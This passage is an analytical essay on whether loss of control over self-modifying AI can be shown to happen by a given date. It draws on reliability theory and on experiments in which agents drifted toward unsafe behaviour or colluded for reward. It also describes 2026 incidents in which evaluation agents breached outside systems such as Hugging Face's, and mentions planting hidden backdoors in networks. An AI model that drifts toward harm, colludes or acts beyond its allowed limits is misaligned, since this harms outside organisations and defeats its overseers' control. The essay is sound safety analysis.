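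Copies of a program can share nearly all their failures. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, its backup guidance computer shut down because a number was too large for the software to convert. The main computer ran the same program and shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later, and the rocket was lost.

Different programs can fail on the same inputs, so using several helps less than one might hope. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students separately write 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the cases, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. Language models show a similar pattern. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that,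 on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

Dakara suggested splitting a superintelligence into a hundred copies and letting only one learn at a time, while the other 99 judged its proposals. That would slow the spread of a new mistake, but it wouldn't expose a flaw that all hundred had from the start.

A defender of substrate-needs convergence cites the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024, although the manufacturer and its regulator both had safety procedures. Workers at the factory had removed the panel and put it back without its bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal, so nobody did the inspection that should have followed, and one missing record caused several safeguards to fail. The example supports the defender's point that control fails where nobody thought to look,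 but the rarity of aircraft accidents shows that layered safeguards can work well for a long time. How long they would work in a self-modifying system depends mainly on beta, which testers could estimate by planting faults and counting how often several safeguards miss the same one.

### Meanings and side effects

Ellen accepts that engineers can correct errors in bits with high confidence, and that backups work well in aviation, where the code isn't constantly changing. But he objects that these methods don't extend to what the bits mean or to what the machinery does to its surroundings.

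Any difference between a stored file and its original is an error, but a system that learns is supposed to change, so someone has to decide which changes are errors. Ellen thinks this becomes harder at each higher level of organisation, from bits to circuits to networks to whole factories. He cites a result that someone who controls a neural network's random starting values can plant hidden behaviour in it. Even an inspector with full access to the network could not feasibly find an input that reveals the behaviour. Because the behaviour is planted deliberately, the result shows that undetectable faults can exist but not how often they would arise by accident.

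*AGI and Lock-in* offers a partial answer. An institution could store the original minds that understood its values, as well as a text describing those values. When a new question came up, it could run a fresh copy of one of those minds, ask for its judgement and then reset it, so that the judge never drifted. In the greenhouse, this would mean keeping the first version of the program that recognises living plants and using it to decide every doubtful case. The method works as long as the old program can still judge the new cases. A program from the first year might not recognise a plant bred in the fiftieth, and if it were trained on new plants, it would no longer be the original. Experimenters could freeze a copy of a trained model and measure how quickly its judgements lose accuracy as the cases change.

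Ellen also argues that monitoring can't keep up. Tracking every side effect of one piece of code takes many other pieces of code, each with side effects of its own, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. This argument would be decisive if control required tracking every effect, but control only requires keeping effects within limits. A gardener with a thermometer can keep a greenhouse warm without knowing how the air moves around each leaf. Ellen considers temperature a misleading example, because people depend on countless other conditions that nobody measures. Still, illness would reveal problems with many of those conditions at once, including some that nobody had thought of, though the warning would help only if the harm built up slowly enough for people to respond.

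This makes delay important, a point Ellen also raises. The effects of new code may already be compounding while a monitor is still examining it. If a harmful effect doubles every day and correction takes ten days, the effect grows about a thousandfold in that time. If it doubles every month, it grows by only about a quarter. The dispute about speed therefore depends on the ratio of correction time to doubling time. Both can be measured for a given kind of effect, such as the spread of a faulty update, but effects that nobody has noticed are harder to include.

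### Sandberg's threshold

Sandberg expects AI to have an error threshold like von Neumann's. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he suggests that below this threshold, designers could combine unreliable AI processes into much more reliable ones, with some loss of efficiency. He doesn't know where the threshold is and doubts that anyone does, but he thinks the field may cross it in the next few years.

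He also distinguishes predictability from reliability. People can trust a reliable system without knowing exactly what it will do, as a child can trust a good parent. His example of a reliable system is the internet, where many different machines work together without relying on the others to function properly or send truthful information. The distinction weakens the inference from steps 1 and 2 to step 5, because a system that can't foresee all its effects may still respond well to whatever happens.

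Von Neumann could calculate his threshold because each gate had a known correct output and the errors were independent. Either condition might fail for an AI system that judges whether a change to its own goals is acceptable. Researchers could test for a threshold by giving more and more copies of a system the same long tasks and combining their answers. The combined failure rate should keep falling as copies are added if their errors are independent and rare enough, but it will level off if the copies share errors. This test needs tasks whose right answers are known, whereas the hard cases in Ellen's argument are those where nobody knows the right answer in time.

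### Petillo's model

Petillo's formula y = x^a − x^b turns step 5 into a comparison between the growth of control (x^a) and the growth of what has to be controlled (x^b). Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world. If a is 1 and b is 2, the effect is best when x is one half, falls to zero when x is 1, and reaches −90 when x is 10. If a is 2 and b is 1, y is +90 when x is 10.

Petillo separates two premises. The first is that b exceeds a, so the need for control grows faster than control does. Proposals for layered security systems dispute this. The second is that an AI with x below 1 is too weak to prevent disaster, for example by stopping other people from building a more dangerous system. Proposals for an AI that deliberately limits itself dispute this one.

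The break-even point is at x = 1 because of how he wrote the formula. If control starts out 100 times as strong as it needs to be, the formula becomes y = 100x^a − x^b. Control then falls behind when x reaches 100 if b exceeds a by 1, or when x reaches 10²⁰ if b exceeds a by only 0.1. An AI whose capability started at 1 and doubled every year would reach the first point in under seven years and the second in about 66. If capability grows without limit, comparing a with b settles claim (c) within the model, but the date also depends on the initial margin and how far b exceeds a.

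Researchers could look for the gap by planting harmful modifications in successive generations of AI systems and recording what proportion each system's own monitors caught and how much computing power they used. If monitors needed an ever larger share of a system's computing power to catch the same proportion, that would be evidence that b exceeds a. A steady or falling share would be evidence against it over the range tested. To test the second premise, researchers would need to measure separately how much an AI can do to prevent disasters while it remains simple enough for its monitors to cover.

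## What has been measured in systems that modify themselves

Since 2025, several research groups have let agents built on language models change their own weights, memory or code, and have tested how safe the agents were afterwards. These experiments measure how much safety an agent loses per round of self-modification, which the theorems leave open. They can't test substrate-needs convergence directly, because none of the agents is self-sufficient.

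### Decline through training and memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied both training and memory. In one experiment, two models with 7 billion parameters set themselves coding problems and trained on their own attempts for 200 steps. Their rate of safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests, measured every ten steps, fell gradually. In another experiment, a much larger coding model kept the same weights but spent three rounds writing down strategies from its past work. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code at the start and 54.4 per cent when it had its notes, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Both experiments compared each model with itself before it changed.

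The notes in that comparison also make the model's input longer, and a long input can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents used seven models with fixed weights and collected notes from harmless tasks only. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful browser tasks the agent carried out rose from 37 to 51 per cent when it used the notes. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the share was 38 per cent, so the content of the notes accounts for nearly all of the rise. The notes described how to complete tasks and contained little about when to refuse.

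Zhao and colleagues also repeated their safety test every 20 steps in a simulated household. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. In a longer run of over 800 steps, the share of unsafe web tasks that one model carried out rose from about 52 per cent to just over 55 per cent, a difference of about 20 cases in a test of 657.

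### What the surroundings reward

An agent's surroundings can also weaken a trained habit. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave agents mathematical problems and a tool that cost more to use but made hard problems easier to get right. The agents first saw up to five easy problems, which they could solve without the tool, and then attempted hard ones. A small model trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool did so on 57.3 per cent of hard problems at the start, 41.4 per cent after one easy problem and 17.2 per cent after five. The same model without that training fell from 45.2 to 24.8 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini dropped from 58.6 to 47.8 per cent after one easy problem and then stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. Tool use is only a proxy for safety here, since skipping the tool leads to wrong answers but harms nobody.

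In a second experiment, eight agents played three rounds of a game in which collusion was rewarded only if enough of them joined in. Each agent saw what the others had done and earned. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion became more common from round to round. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding. The same learning process therefore made the agents behave better or worse depending on what was rewarded. This is a problem for any argument that self-modification leads to harm whatever the circumstances.

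Wang and colleagues, whose theorem concerns isolated societies of AI agents, ran two such societies for 20 rounds, both built on a model with 8 billion parameters. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other. In the other, agents talked and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then tried to draw harmful answers from the agents with adversarial prompts, and scored the harm from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 in the first society. In the second, it rose more slowly, but the agents became untruthful faster.

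The experiment included no society that stayed unchanged and none that received human correction while it evolved, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. The agents also gave quite harmful answers under attack before they had changed, with a starting score of 3.6. If the score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach the top of the scale after another 36 rounds, so the rise would have to slow or stop by then.

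### How the choice of tests affects the result

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with one that could not change. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. During five tasks, the self-modifying agent could rewrite its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. Five safety tests followed, with self-modification switched off. Across 720 tests with three models, the modified agents failed 43.9 per cent and the unchanged agents failed none.

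The zero results from how the researchers chose the tests. They started with safety tests that the unchanged agent had passed, then reworded them to find versions that only the modified agent would fail. Across all the versions they tried, the modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32 per cent) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24 per cent). That gap is far too large to be chance, but it too comes partly from rewording tests to catch the modified agents. On 242 versions only the unchanged agent failed, either because self-modification sometimes made an agent safer or because of luck. Das and colleagues compare their method to red teaming, in which testers look for possible failures, and it works well for that purpose. But neither percentage estimates how often such agents would fail in ordinary use.

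### Runs with safeguards

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters improve its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness over up to 20 cycles. They tracked a drift index that combines changes in the answers' meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. On average, the index rose at first, levelled off after three to five cycles and stayed below their limit of 0.44. However, they stopped any run that passed the limit, so the later averages exclude the runs that drifted most. The main results compare the three kinds of task with one another, not with runs that had no safeguards. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down within 20 cycles, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent, and its count of 173 out of 189 matches the second.

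An experiment in *DoppelVet* (2026) took an agent's program through ten generations, with and without checks. Each accepted modified version became the next program. Without checks, safety declined at some point in 30.39 per cent of runs, compared with 0.43 per cent when the DoppelVet method vetted proposals. The method still kept about 90 per cent of the opportunities for safe updates, so over ten generations it largely avoided the choice between safety and improvement that Scrivens's theorem imposes in the long run. With a simpler vetting method, safety declined in 10.78 per cent of runs, but more than half of these recovered through later modifications, leaving 4.74 per cent of all runs still worse at the end.

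The safeguards in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) worked less well. They halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 per cent. The failures were concentrated in a few of the agents' paths, so average performance could improve while a few agents deteriorated badly.

### Failure and recovery

A failure counts as loss of control only if it is irreversible, so recovery matters as much as failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check whether an action is permitted, usually to make the programs use fewer resources. They then compared the edited versions with the original.

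After four generations, the researchers introduced a new rule about permissions. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then allowed unauthorised actions, although all of them had been selected with full tests under the old rules. Every unedited program stayed correct. In one recorded case, the edited program had saved money by storing an earlier permission, which could lapse under the new rule without the program detecting it. The program's measured safety would have stayed constant for four generations and then dropped, with no warning in the earlier test results.

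How long the failure lasted depended on how the system chose which program to run. In 48 longer runs, choosing by old test scores kept the same 22 unsafe programs in use up to the hundredth edit, even though a correct program was available in every case. Choosing by fresh tests produced a program that passed all the main tests in every run, though six of those programs failed a separate set of tests.

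The starting point for repairs also mattered. The researchers gave the models six generations to mend 42 programs that had already failed. Fourteen were still unsafe at the end when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the original. In a 12-generation experiment, systems that could return to an earlier version, if it passed the current tests, ended with fully correct programs that cost over 40 per cent less to run, excluding the cost of testing.

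Most failures in this experiment were temporary, so counting how often agents first become unsafe would overstate the risk of losing control for good. In a real system, though, an unauthorised action might do permanent damage before anyone repaired the program.

### The shape of the decline

| Study | Longest series | Compared with | Course of the decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | 200 training steps | Same model before training | Gradual |
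| Zhao and colleagues | Over 800 steps | Same model before, and with longer instructions | Fast at first, then nearly level |
| Han and colleagues | 5 rounds | Same model at the start | Mostly slowing |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 rounds | Same agents at the start | Fairly steady, with fluctuations |
| Das and colleagues | 5 tasks | Agent that could not change | Only one measurement |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 20 cycles | No runs without safeguards | Fast at first, then level |
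| Zhang and colleagues | 100 edits | Unedited program | Sudden, after a rule change |

None of these series clearly accelerates, and several level off, but they are too short to show what happens later. In the 800-step run, the figure rose from 52 to 55 per cent. At that rate it would reach 100 per cent after another 12,000 steps, but if it has already levelled off, it never will. A rise of three percentage points is too small to distinguish between the two.

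Some writers extrapolate anyway. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a loss of 1 per cent per generation becomes 40 per cent after 50 generations. The arithmetic is correct (0.99^50 is about 0.605), but it assumes that every generation loses the same fraction and that nothing is repaired. If each generation also repaired a tenth of the accumulated damage, the loss would level off at about 8 per cent. If nothing were repaired but the nth generation lost only 1/n per cent, the loss after 50 generations would be 4.4 per cent. The experiments give some support to both alternatives, because several declines slowed and Zhang and colleagues' programs often recovered.

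### Constant hazard in long tasks

The best-known evidence of a constant hazard in AI agents comes from their success at long tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had tested agents on software tasks and recorded how long each task takes a skilled person. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, analysed the data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that success fell with task length roughly as it would if the agent had the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task would then have a 25 per cent chance at two hours and a 12.5 per cent chance at three. It would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take about 19 minutes. Ord suggested this happens because a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole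 task.

Later data fit a constant hazard less well. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was that it completed half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant hazard, it should have completed 80 per cent of tasks lasting 93 minutes, but METR estimated that it reached that rate only on tasks lasting 27 minutes. The hazard seems to fall as tasks get longer, perhaps because the model fails some tasks whatever their length and rarely fails others once it has made a good start. Both of METR's estimates have wide margins of error. Newer models don't settle the question, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

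We would learn little about loss of control even from a perfect fit. Ord's analysis measures time in minutes of work by an agent that stays the same, not in modifications. An agent that fails at a task has usually produced a broken program, and someone can run the agent again. Failure can be the safe outcome, since an agent that keeps making mistakes is less able to carry out a harmful plan. An agent may also complete its task perfectly while breaking into another company's computers.

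### From steps to years

The time needed for a given number of rounds depends on what changes in each round. An agent that runs continuously and updates its memory after every half-hour task makes 800 updates in about 17 days. A new generation of a leading model takes longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Reuters reported the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, with at least three versions in between. At about eight weeks per version, 20 generations take three years and 50 take nearly eight.

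These models don't yet produce their successors alone. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. The laboratories reported all these figures themselves. If the figures are roughly right, people still have a chance to repair each generation before the next, a step that the 40 per cent calculation leaves out. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months suggests that this chance may not last.

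We can use the *DoppelVet* results to estimate when decline would occur if we assume a constant hazard. A decline in 30.39 per cent of runs over ten generations implies a hazard of 3.6 per cent per generation, and a 50 per cent chance of decline within 19 generations. That is 19 days if each generation takes a day, or about three years if each takes eight weeks. With the vetting method, the chance reaches 50 per cent after about 1,600 generations, which is 4.4 years at one generation a day and nearly 250 years at eight weeks each. These estimates are for a measurable decline in safety, which falls well short of loss of control, and ten generations can't show whether the hazard is constant.

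The chance that some agent does something irreversible also grows with the number of agents. One OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 involved about 1,200 agents, according to an investigation by METR. If that many agents each updated their memory every half-hour, they would make 57,600 updates a day. If each update had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to something irreversible, a single agent would take about 40 years to reach an even chance of it, but the group would take 12 days. Running agents side by side doesn't make any of them drift faster, unless they share a memory or learn from one another.

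### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

The evaluation with 1,200 agents was meant to test hacking skills, but between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of them took part. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

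Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent contacted a chatbot outside the company, according to the Press Trust of India.

In each case the agents had effects beyond the limits their developers had set, and at Hugging Face this happened within days. The developers could still stop the agents, so this was not a full loss of control, but some consequences of a break-in, such as the copying of private data, can't be reversed. These cases are a reason to take seriously the possibility that control could fail badly in the next few years.

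These breaches don't support the proofs of eventual failure. METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic described its own tests as misconfigured. Neither explanation involves a long series of self-modifications, and an agent that had never changed itself could have done the same things on its first day. To learn whether self-modification makes such breaches more likely, researchers would have to run the same tests on successive versions of one agent and on an unmodified copy.

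## What a proof with a date would need

To turn measurements of self-modifying agents into a bounded-time claim, someone would have to establish a statement of this form:

for every agent in class A, P(τ ≤ T) ≥ q

Here τ is the time when control is lost, T is a date, q is a probability, and A is a class of agents, such as all those that rewrite their own code while running a country's power grid. No argument examined so far establishes such a statement with T in years. Each lacks at least one of six things: a recognisable event, a reason the system can't recover, a link to calendar time, a minimum hazard, an account of how failures depend on one another, and measurable quantities.

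### An event that people can recognise

τ has no value unless somebody could tell that the event had happened. The theorem by Wang and colleagues about isolated societies of agents fails on this point. It describes how far a society's outputs diverge from human standards but sets no level of divergence that counts as losing control, so even an exact formula for the divergence would give no date.

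Ellen's limits are the environmental conditions that humans need to survive. They come closer to defining a recognisable event, because instruments could measure some of them, such as the oxygen in the air.

The words "cannot be brought back" in the definition of loss of control cause a separate problem, because they refer to the future. If the greenhouse heating has been off for an hour, no thermometer can show whether somebody will turn it on again. Once the plants have died, though, turning it on can't save them. A proof with a date needs an event like the plants' death, which observers can date and which rules out recovery.

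### Recovery and first-passage time

A formula for how often a system goes wrong gives the wrong date for loss of control if the system usually recovers. The projection by Lin and colleagues that agents lose 40 per cent of their safety after 50 generations had this weakness because it left out repairs.

A model with three states shows how much repairs can matter. The system is in control, slipping or lost. It moves from control to slipping at rate a, repairs return it to control at rate r, and it moves from slipping to lost at rate b. It cannot leave the lost state. The first-passage time is the time until a system first enters a given state, here the lost state.

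Let m be the mean time to loss for a system in control, and s the mean time for a system that is slipping. A system in control takes 1/a years on average to slip, so

m = 1/a + s.

A slip lasts 1/(b + r) years on average. With probability r/(b + r) it ends in recovery, and the system then has another m years to go on average, so

s = 1/(b + r) + m × r/(b + r).

Solving the two equations gives

m = (a + b + r)/(ab).

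Suppose the greenhouse program slips about once a year (a = 1), and an uncorrected slip takes ten years on average to become permanent (b = 0.1). The table shows the effect of correcting slips faster.

| Recovery rate r, per year | Average time to correct a slip, if it stays correctable | Mean time to loss | Chance of loss within a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | never corrected | 11 years | over 99.9% |
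| 1 | a year | 21 years | 99% |
| 10 | five weeks | 111 years | 59% |
| 100 | under four days | 1,011 years | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | nine hours | 10,011 years | 1.0% |

Loss is certain in every row, because the slips never stop and each has some chance of becoming permanent. That chance is about 9 per cent per slip when r = 1 and about 0.1 per cent when r = 100. The same proof that loss is certain would apply to the gardener who takes a year to respond and the one who takes four days.

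In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) studied robots walking on rough ground. On many kinds of random terrain, such a robot is certain to fall eventually but may walk for a very long time first. They think it is misleading to call such a machine unstable, so they borrow the word "metastable" from physics. Slides from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory describe the process as a slow leak into a state of failure, where the average time to failure (the mean first-passage time) is one divided by the leak rate.

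Byl and Tedrake's simplest machine is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, which rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. The slope averages 8 degrees and varies randomly between steps, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The wheel fails when it is too slow to complete a step. They divided its range of speeds into 250 values and calculated the probability of going from each value to every other in one step. The mean time to failure from any speed is then one step plus the average of the mean times from the speeds that may follow. Solving the resulting equations gave a mean of about 643,600 steps, or roughly a week at one step a second.

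Proving that the wheel must eventually fail requires only that some run of bad slopes could stop it from any speed. Calculating the figure of 643,600 requires the whole table of probabilities, which Byl and Tedrake had because they had specified the terrain and knew the mechanics. They also found that the wheel's starting speed stops mattering within a few steps. The chance of failure at each step is therefore nearly constant, and the chance of failure within the first 10,000 steps is about 1.5 per cent. A self-modifying agent's chance of failure may never become this steady, since each version inherits changes from the last.

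A proof could give a date without an exact figure. If someone showed that the mean time to loss is at most M years, the chance that control lasts longer than T years would be at most M/T. For the gardener who takes a year to respond, M is 21, so the chance of keeping control for a century is at most 21 per cent. This bound is crude, since the true figure is under 1 per cent.

### A clock

Scrivens comes closer than most to a result about finite time. He sets a finite-horizon ceiling on how many improvements a classifier can accept without exceeding its risk budget. But the ceiling depends on the number of proposals, not on years.

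To give a date, a proof needs a minimum rate of self-modification. Measuring how fast present systems modify themselves would not be enough to convert a number of proposals into years, because an agent could slow down. If it can wait as long as it likes, its ten-thousandth modification may never happen, and a theorem about ten thousand modifications then gives no date. Competition between developers might supply a minimum rate, since a company whose system improves slowly may lose its customers. That is an economic premise and would need separate evidence.

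### A lower bound on the hazard

Control engineers already have a theorem about the chance of losing control by a stated time. Harold Kushner, an American control theorist, developed it in the 1960s, and Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, gave a way to apply it by computer. They had in mind machines such as a small aircraft flying between trees in a strong wind. If the disturbances have no upper limit, such a machine will eventually go out of control with probability 1, so a guarantee for all time is impossible. Steinhardt and Tedrake instead put an upper bound on the chance of failure over a fixed period. In one example, they bound the chance that a pendulum balanced upright tips more than 30 degrees within an hour, which they divide into 360,000 steps.

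The method gives every state of the system a score that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe region. Suppose the score starts at γ or less and rises by at most β a year on average while the system stays in the safe region. In the form given by Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, the chance of leaving the safe region by time T is then at most

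γ + βT.

If the score is frozen at the moment the system leaves, its average at time T is at most γ + βT. The score is at least 1 in every case where the system has left by then and never below zero in the others, so the probability that it has left is no higher than the average, and therefore at most γ + βT.

In the three-state model, we can give control a score of 0, loss a score of 1, and slipping a score of b/(b + r), which is the chance that a slip ends in loss. While the system is slipping, the average score doesn't change. While it is in control, the score rises by ab/(b + r) a year on average. With r = 100, that is about 0.001 a year, so the chance of loss within a century is at most 10 per cent, which is close to the true figure of 9.4 per cent.

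With r = 1, the score rises by 0.09 a year and the bound reaches 100 per cent after 11 years. The true chance of loss by then is 40 per cent. A bound of 100 per cent is uninformative, because every probability is at most 100 per cent. If β were set too high, the bound would also reach 100 per cent for a system that never failed.

Kushner's theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of losing control. An engineer needs such a bound to call a machine safe enough, but it can't show that control will fail. An impossibility proof needs a lower bound on the probability of loss, or equivalently an upper bound on the probability of staying in control.

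Such ceilings exist for some systems. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, point out that methods of Kushner's type usually don't provide them, and obtain them by reversing inequalities. The idea is easiest to see for a quantity that has a maximum M and rises by at least β a step on average for as long as the system stays in the safe region. If the quantity starts at v, the chance of staying in the region for N steps is at most

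(M − v)/(βN),

because otherwise its average would have to exceed its maximum. Suppose the number of hidden faults in the greenhouse program starts at 0, can't exceed 100, and must rise by at least 2 a year on average while the program is in control. Then the chance that control lasts 200 years is at most 25 per cent. Xue and colleagues extend the method to quantities with no maximum.

The argument for substrate-needs convergence would need to identify a quantity that must grow by at least a stated amount each year to set a date. Its central premise is that preserving a system's goals takes more control than any system can have. This implies a shortfall, but it doesn't identify such a quantity.

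The floor also has to hold against the agent's best countermeasures. Xue and colleagues study systems that follow fixed rules under random disturbances, with no controller that could change its methods in response. A self-modifying agent could add monitors, return to an earlier version or ask people for help. Santoyo and colleagues have an easier task, because they need only one controller that keeps the chance of failure below a chosen limit, and they search for it by computer. Finding one would also refute any claim that no controller for the same system could do as well.

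Switching itself off is a countermeasure that defeats every general proof, because the agent then makes no more modifications and its hazard from that source is zero. The class A has to exclude this case, perhaps by requiring the agent to do a certain amount of work each year. Petillo answered proposals for a self-limiting AI by saying that someone else would then build an unlimited one. That may be true, but the hazard would then come from competition between developers. A date would depend on how long the unlimited system took to build and whether the self-limiting one could stop its developers.

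### Dependence between failures

Dakara's ten thousand layers of defence would postpone failure for a very long time only if no single cause could disable them together. People who argue that failure is coming have the opposite problem when they add up many dangers, because the total overstates the risk if those dangers share a cause.

Suppose an agent has a thousand subsystems, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing this year, and any one failure is fatal. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If the subsystems can only fail together, from a single cause, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Shared causes therefore reduce the danger when any one failure is fatal, because they concentrate the failures in the same few years, even though they make a set of backups more dangerous.

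If we don't know how the subsystems' failures depend on each other, we can prove only that the chance of at least one failing is no lower than the chance for the subsystem most likely to fail. It may be no higher, so an argument that a vast system must fail soon because it has so many parts needs evidence that many of those parts can fail separately.

### Quantities that someone can measure

Landry specifies an event and estimates that it will happen in less than 500 years, but he gives no derivation, so nobody can check which of his assumptions makes the figure 500 instead of 50 or 50,000.

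A formula is of limited use when its inputs are uncertain. In the three-state model with r = 100, if observers know each of the three rates only to within a factor of ten in either direction, the mean time to loss could be anything from 2 years to a million years. The errors multiply because the mean time is close to r/(ab) when recovery is fast.

The experiments on self-modifying agents have begun to measure how often agents slip and how often they recover. The rate b, at which slips become permanent, is harder to measure. A long record without permanent loss puts an upper limit on the hazard, but a claim that control will be lost by a certain date needs a lower limit above zero, which such a record can't provide. The evidence would have to come from permanent failures in sealed test systems, where the worst outcome is something like a ruined greenhouse. Someone would then have to show that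 slips become permanent at least as often in the larger system as in the test systems.

### Boltzmann and the waiting time

Physicists had a similar dispute. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that an isolated mechanical system confined to a limited region will eventually return arbitrarily close to almost any state it starts in. In 1896 Ernst Zermelo used the theorem against Ludwig Boltzmann's account of why gases settle into equilibrium. If air spreads from one half of a box into the whole of it, Poincaré's theorem implies that the air will eventually gather in the first half again, which Boltzmann's theory seemed to rule out.

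Boltzmann accepted the theorem and estimated the waiting time for a cubic centimetre of gas as a number with trillions of digits. He argued that his theory was statistical, and that a departure from it that takes so long to occur has no bearing on anything people will observe.

A simpler calculation shows how the number becomes so large. If each of N molecules is equally likely to be in either half of the box, all of them are in the left half in one arrangement out of 2^N. Mark Kac proved in general form in 1947 that the mean time between returns to a set of states is one divided by the probability of that set. If the molecules rearrange themselves a trillion times a second, 20 molecules gather in the left half about once every microsecond. A hundred molecules do so about once every 40 billion years, although the same theorem guarantees the return in both cases.

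Boltzmann's estimate had a defined event, a clock (the speed of the molecules), and a count of the possible states. It also had an enormous margin for error. If it had been too high by a factor of a billion, correcting it would have removed only nine of its trillions of digits. Nobody who discusses self-modifying agents has a comparable margin, as the range from 2 years to a million shows.

The comparison with AI is otherwise loose. Poincaré's theorem covers isolated systems that obey fixed laws of motion, whereas a self-modifying agent takes in energy and may grow. Nothing in the gas acts to prevent its return. The return is also temporary, since the air soon spreads out again, while loss of control is permanent by definition.

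Boltzmann's reply is still a good model for critics of the claim that control must eventually be lost, because he calculated how long the return would take rather than only saying that it might take a very long time. The critics who suggest that an AI system might stay under control until the heat death of the universe have offered no comparable calculation. Until someone does, the missing date is a reason to doubt that the loss will come soon, but it is not evidence that the loss will come late.

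### How far ahead an agent can forecast

Petillo tried to show why control breaks down by comparing two kinds of system. In a gas, the movements of individual molecules average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. In the three-body problem, where three objects move under one another's gravity, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. He suggested that an AI acting on the whole world faces something more like the three-body problem.

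This comparison does lead to a date. If a forecast starts with a small error that grows exponentially at rate λ, the error reaches the largest tolerable size after

(1/λ) × ln(tolerance/error)

years. Suppose the starting error is 10⁻¹⁰ of the tolerance and grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every year. The forecast then fails after about 23 years. Better instruments help surprisingly little, because measurements a thousand times as accurate add only about 7 years. A forecast for a whole century would need a starting error of less than 10⁻⁴³ of the tolerance. If the world behaves like this, Landry is right that a superintelligence could not predict in detail the effects of its own existence over the next few hundred years.

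But if the agent repeats its measurements every year with the same accuracy, the error never grows beyond about three times its starting size, and the 23 years start again each time. So an agent that can't forecast the year 2100 now could still be in control in 2100.

Spacecraft operators control a real three-body system in this way. The solar observatory SOHO circles a point between the Earth and the Sun where orbits are unstable, and an error in its path grows by a factor of e roughly every three weeks. Without corrections, it would drift away within months. Its operators have kept it there for more than 25 years by tracking its position and firing its thrusters every few months. In June 1998 they lost contact with it for over a month and then recovered it. In the three-state model, this is a slip followed by a return to control.

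This reply works only for effects that someone measures while they can still be corrected. If an action's harm appears after 40 years, when nobody can undo it, a 23-year forecast would be too short. Releasing an organism that spreads by itself might be such an action. Petillo's comparison therefore points to a real danger, but getting a date for loss of control from it would require showing how often an AI system must take such actions, even if it avoids them whenever it can.

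### Can any record count against "eventually"?

An undated claim is also hard to test. However long control has lasted, a defender can say that the failure is still to come.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider described this difficulty precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985). If a program that may run forever violates a safety property, it does so at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. "The temperature never falls below zero" is a safety property, because one reading can refute it. A liveness property is one that any finite run could still go on to satisfy. "The program eventually reports its results" is a liveness property, because however long we have waited, the report could still come later.

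The claim that control will eventually fail is a liveness property, although such properties usually describe something desirable. No finite record of control holding can refute it, because a loss could still follow. The claim that control will never fail is a safety property, which a single observed failure would refute.

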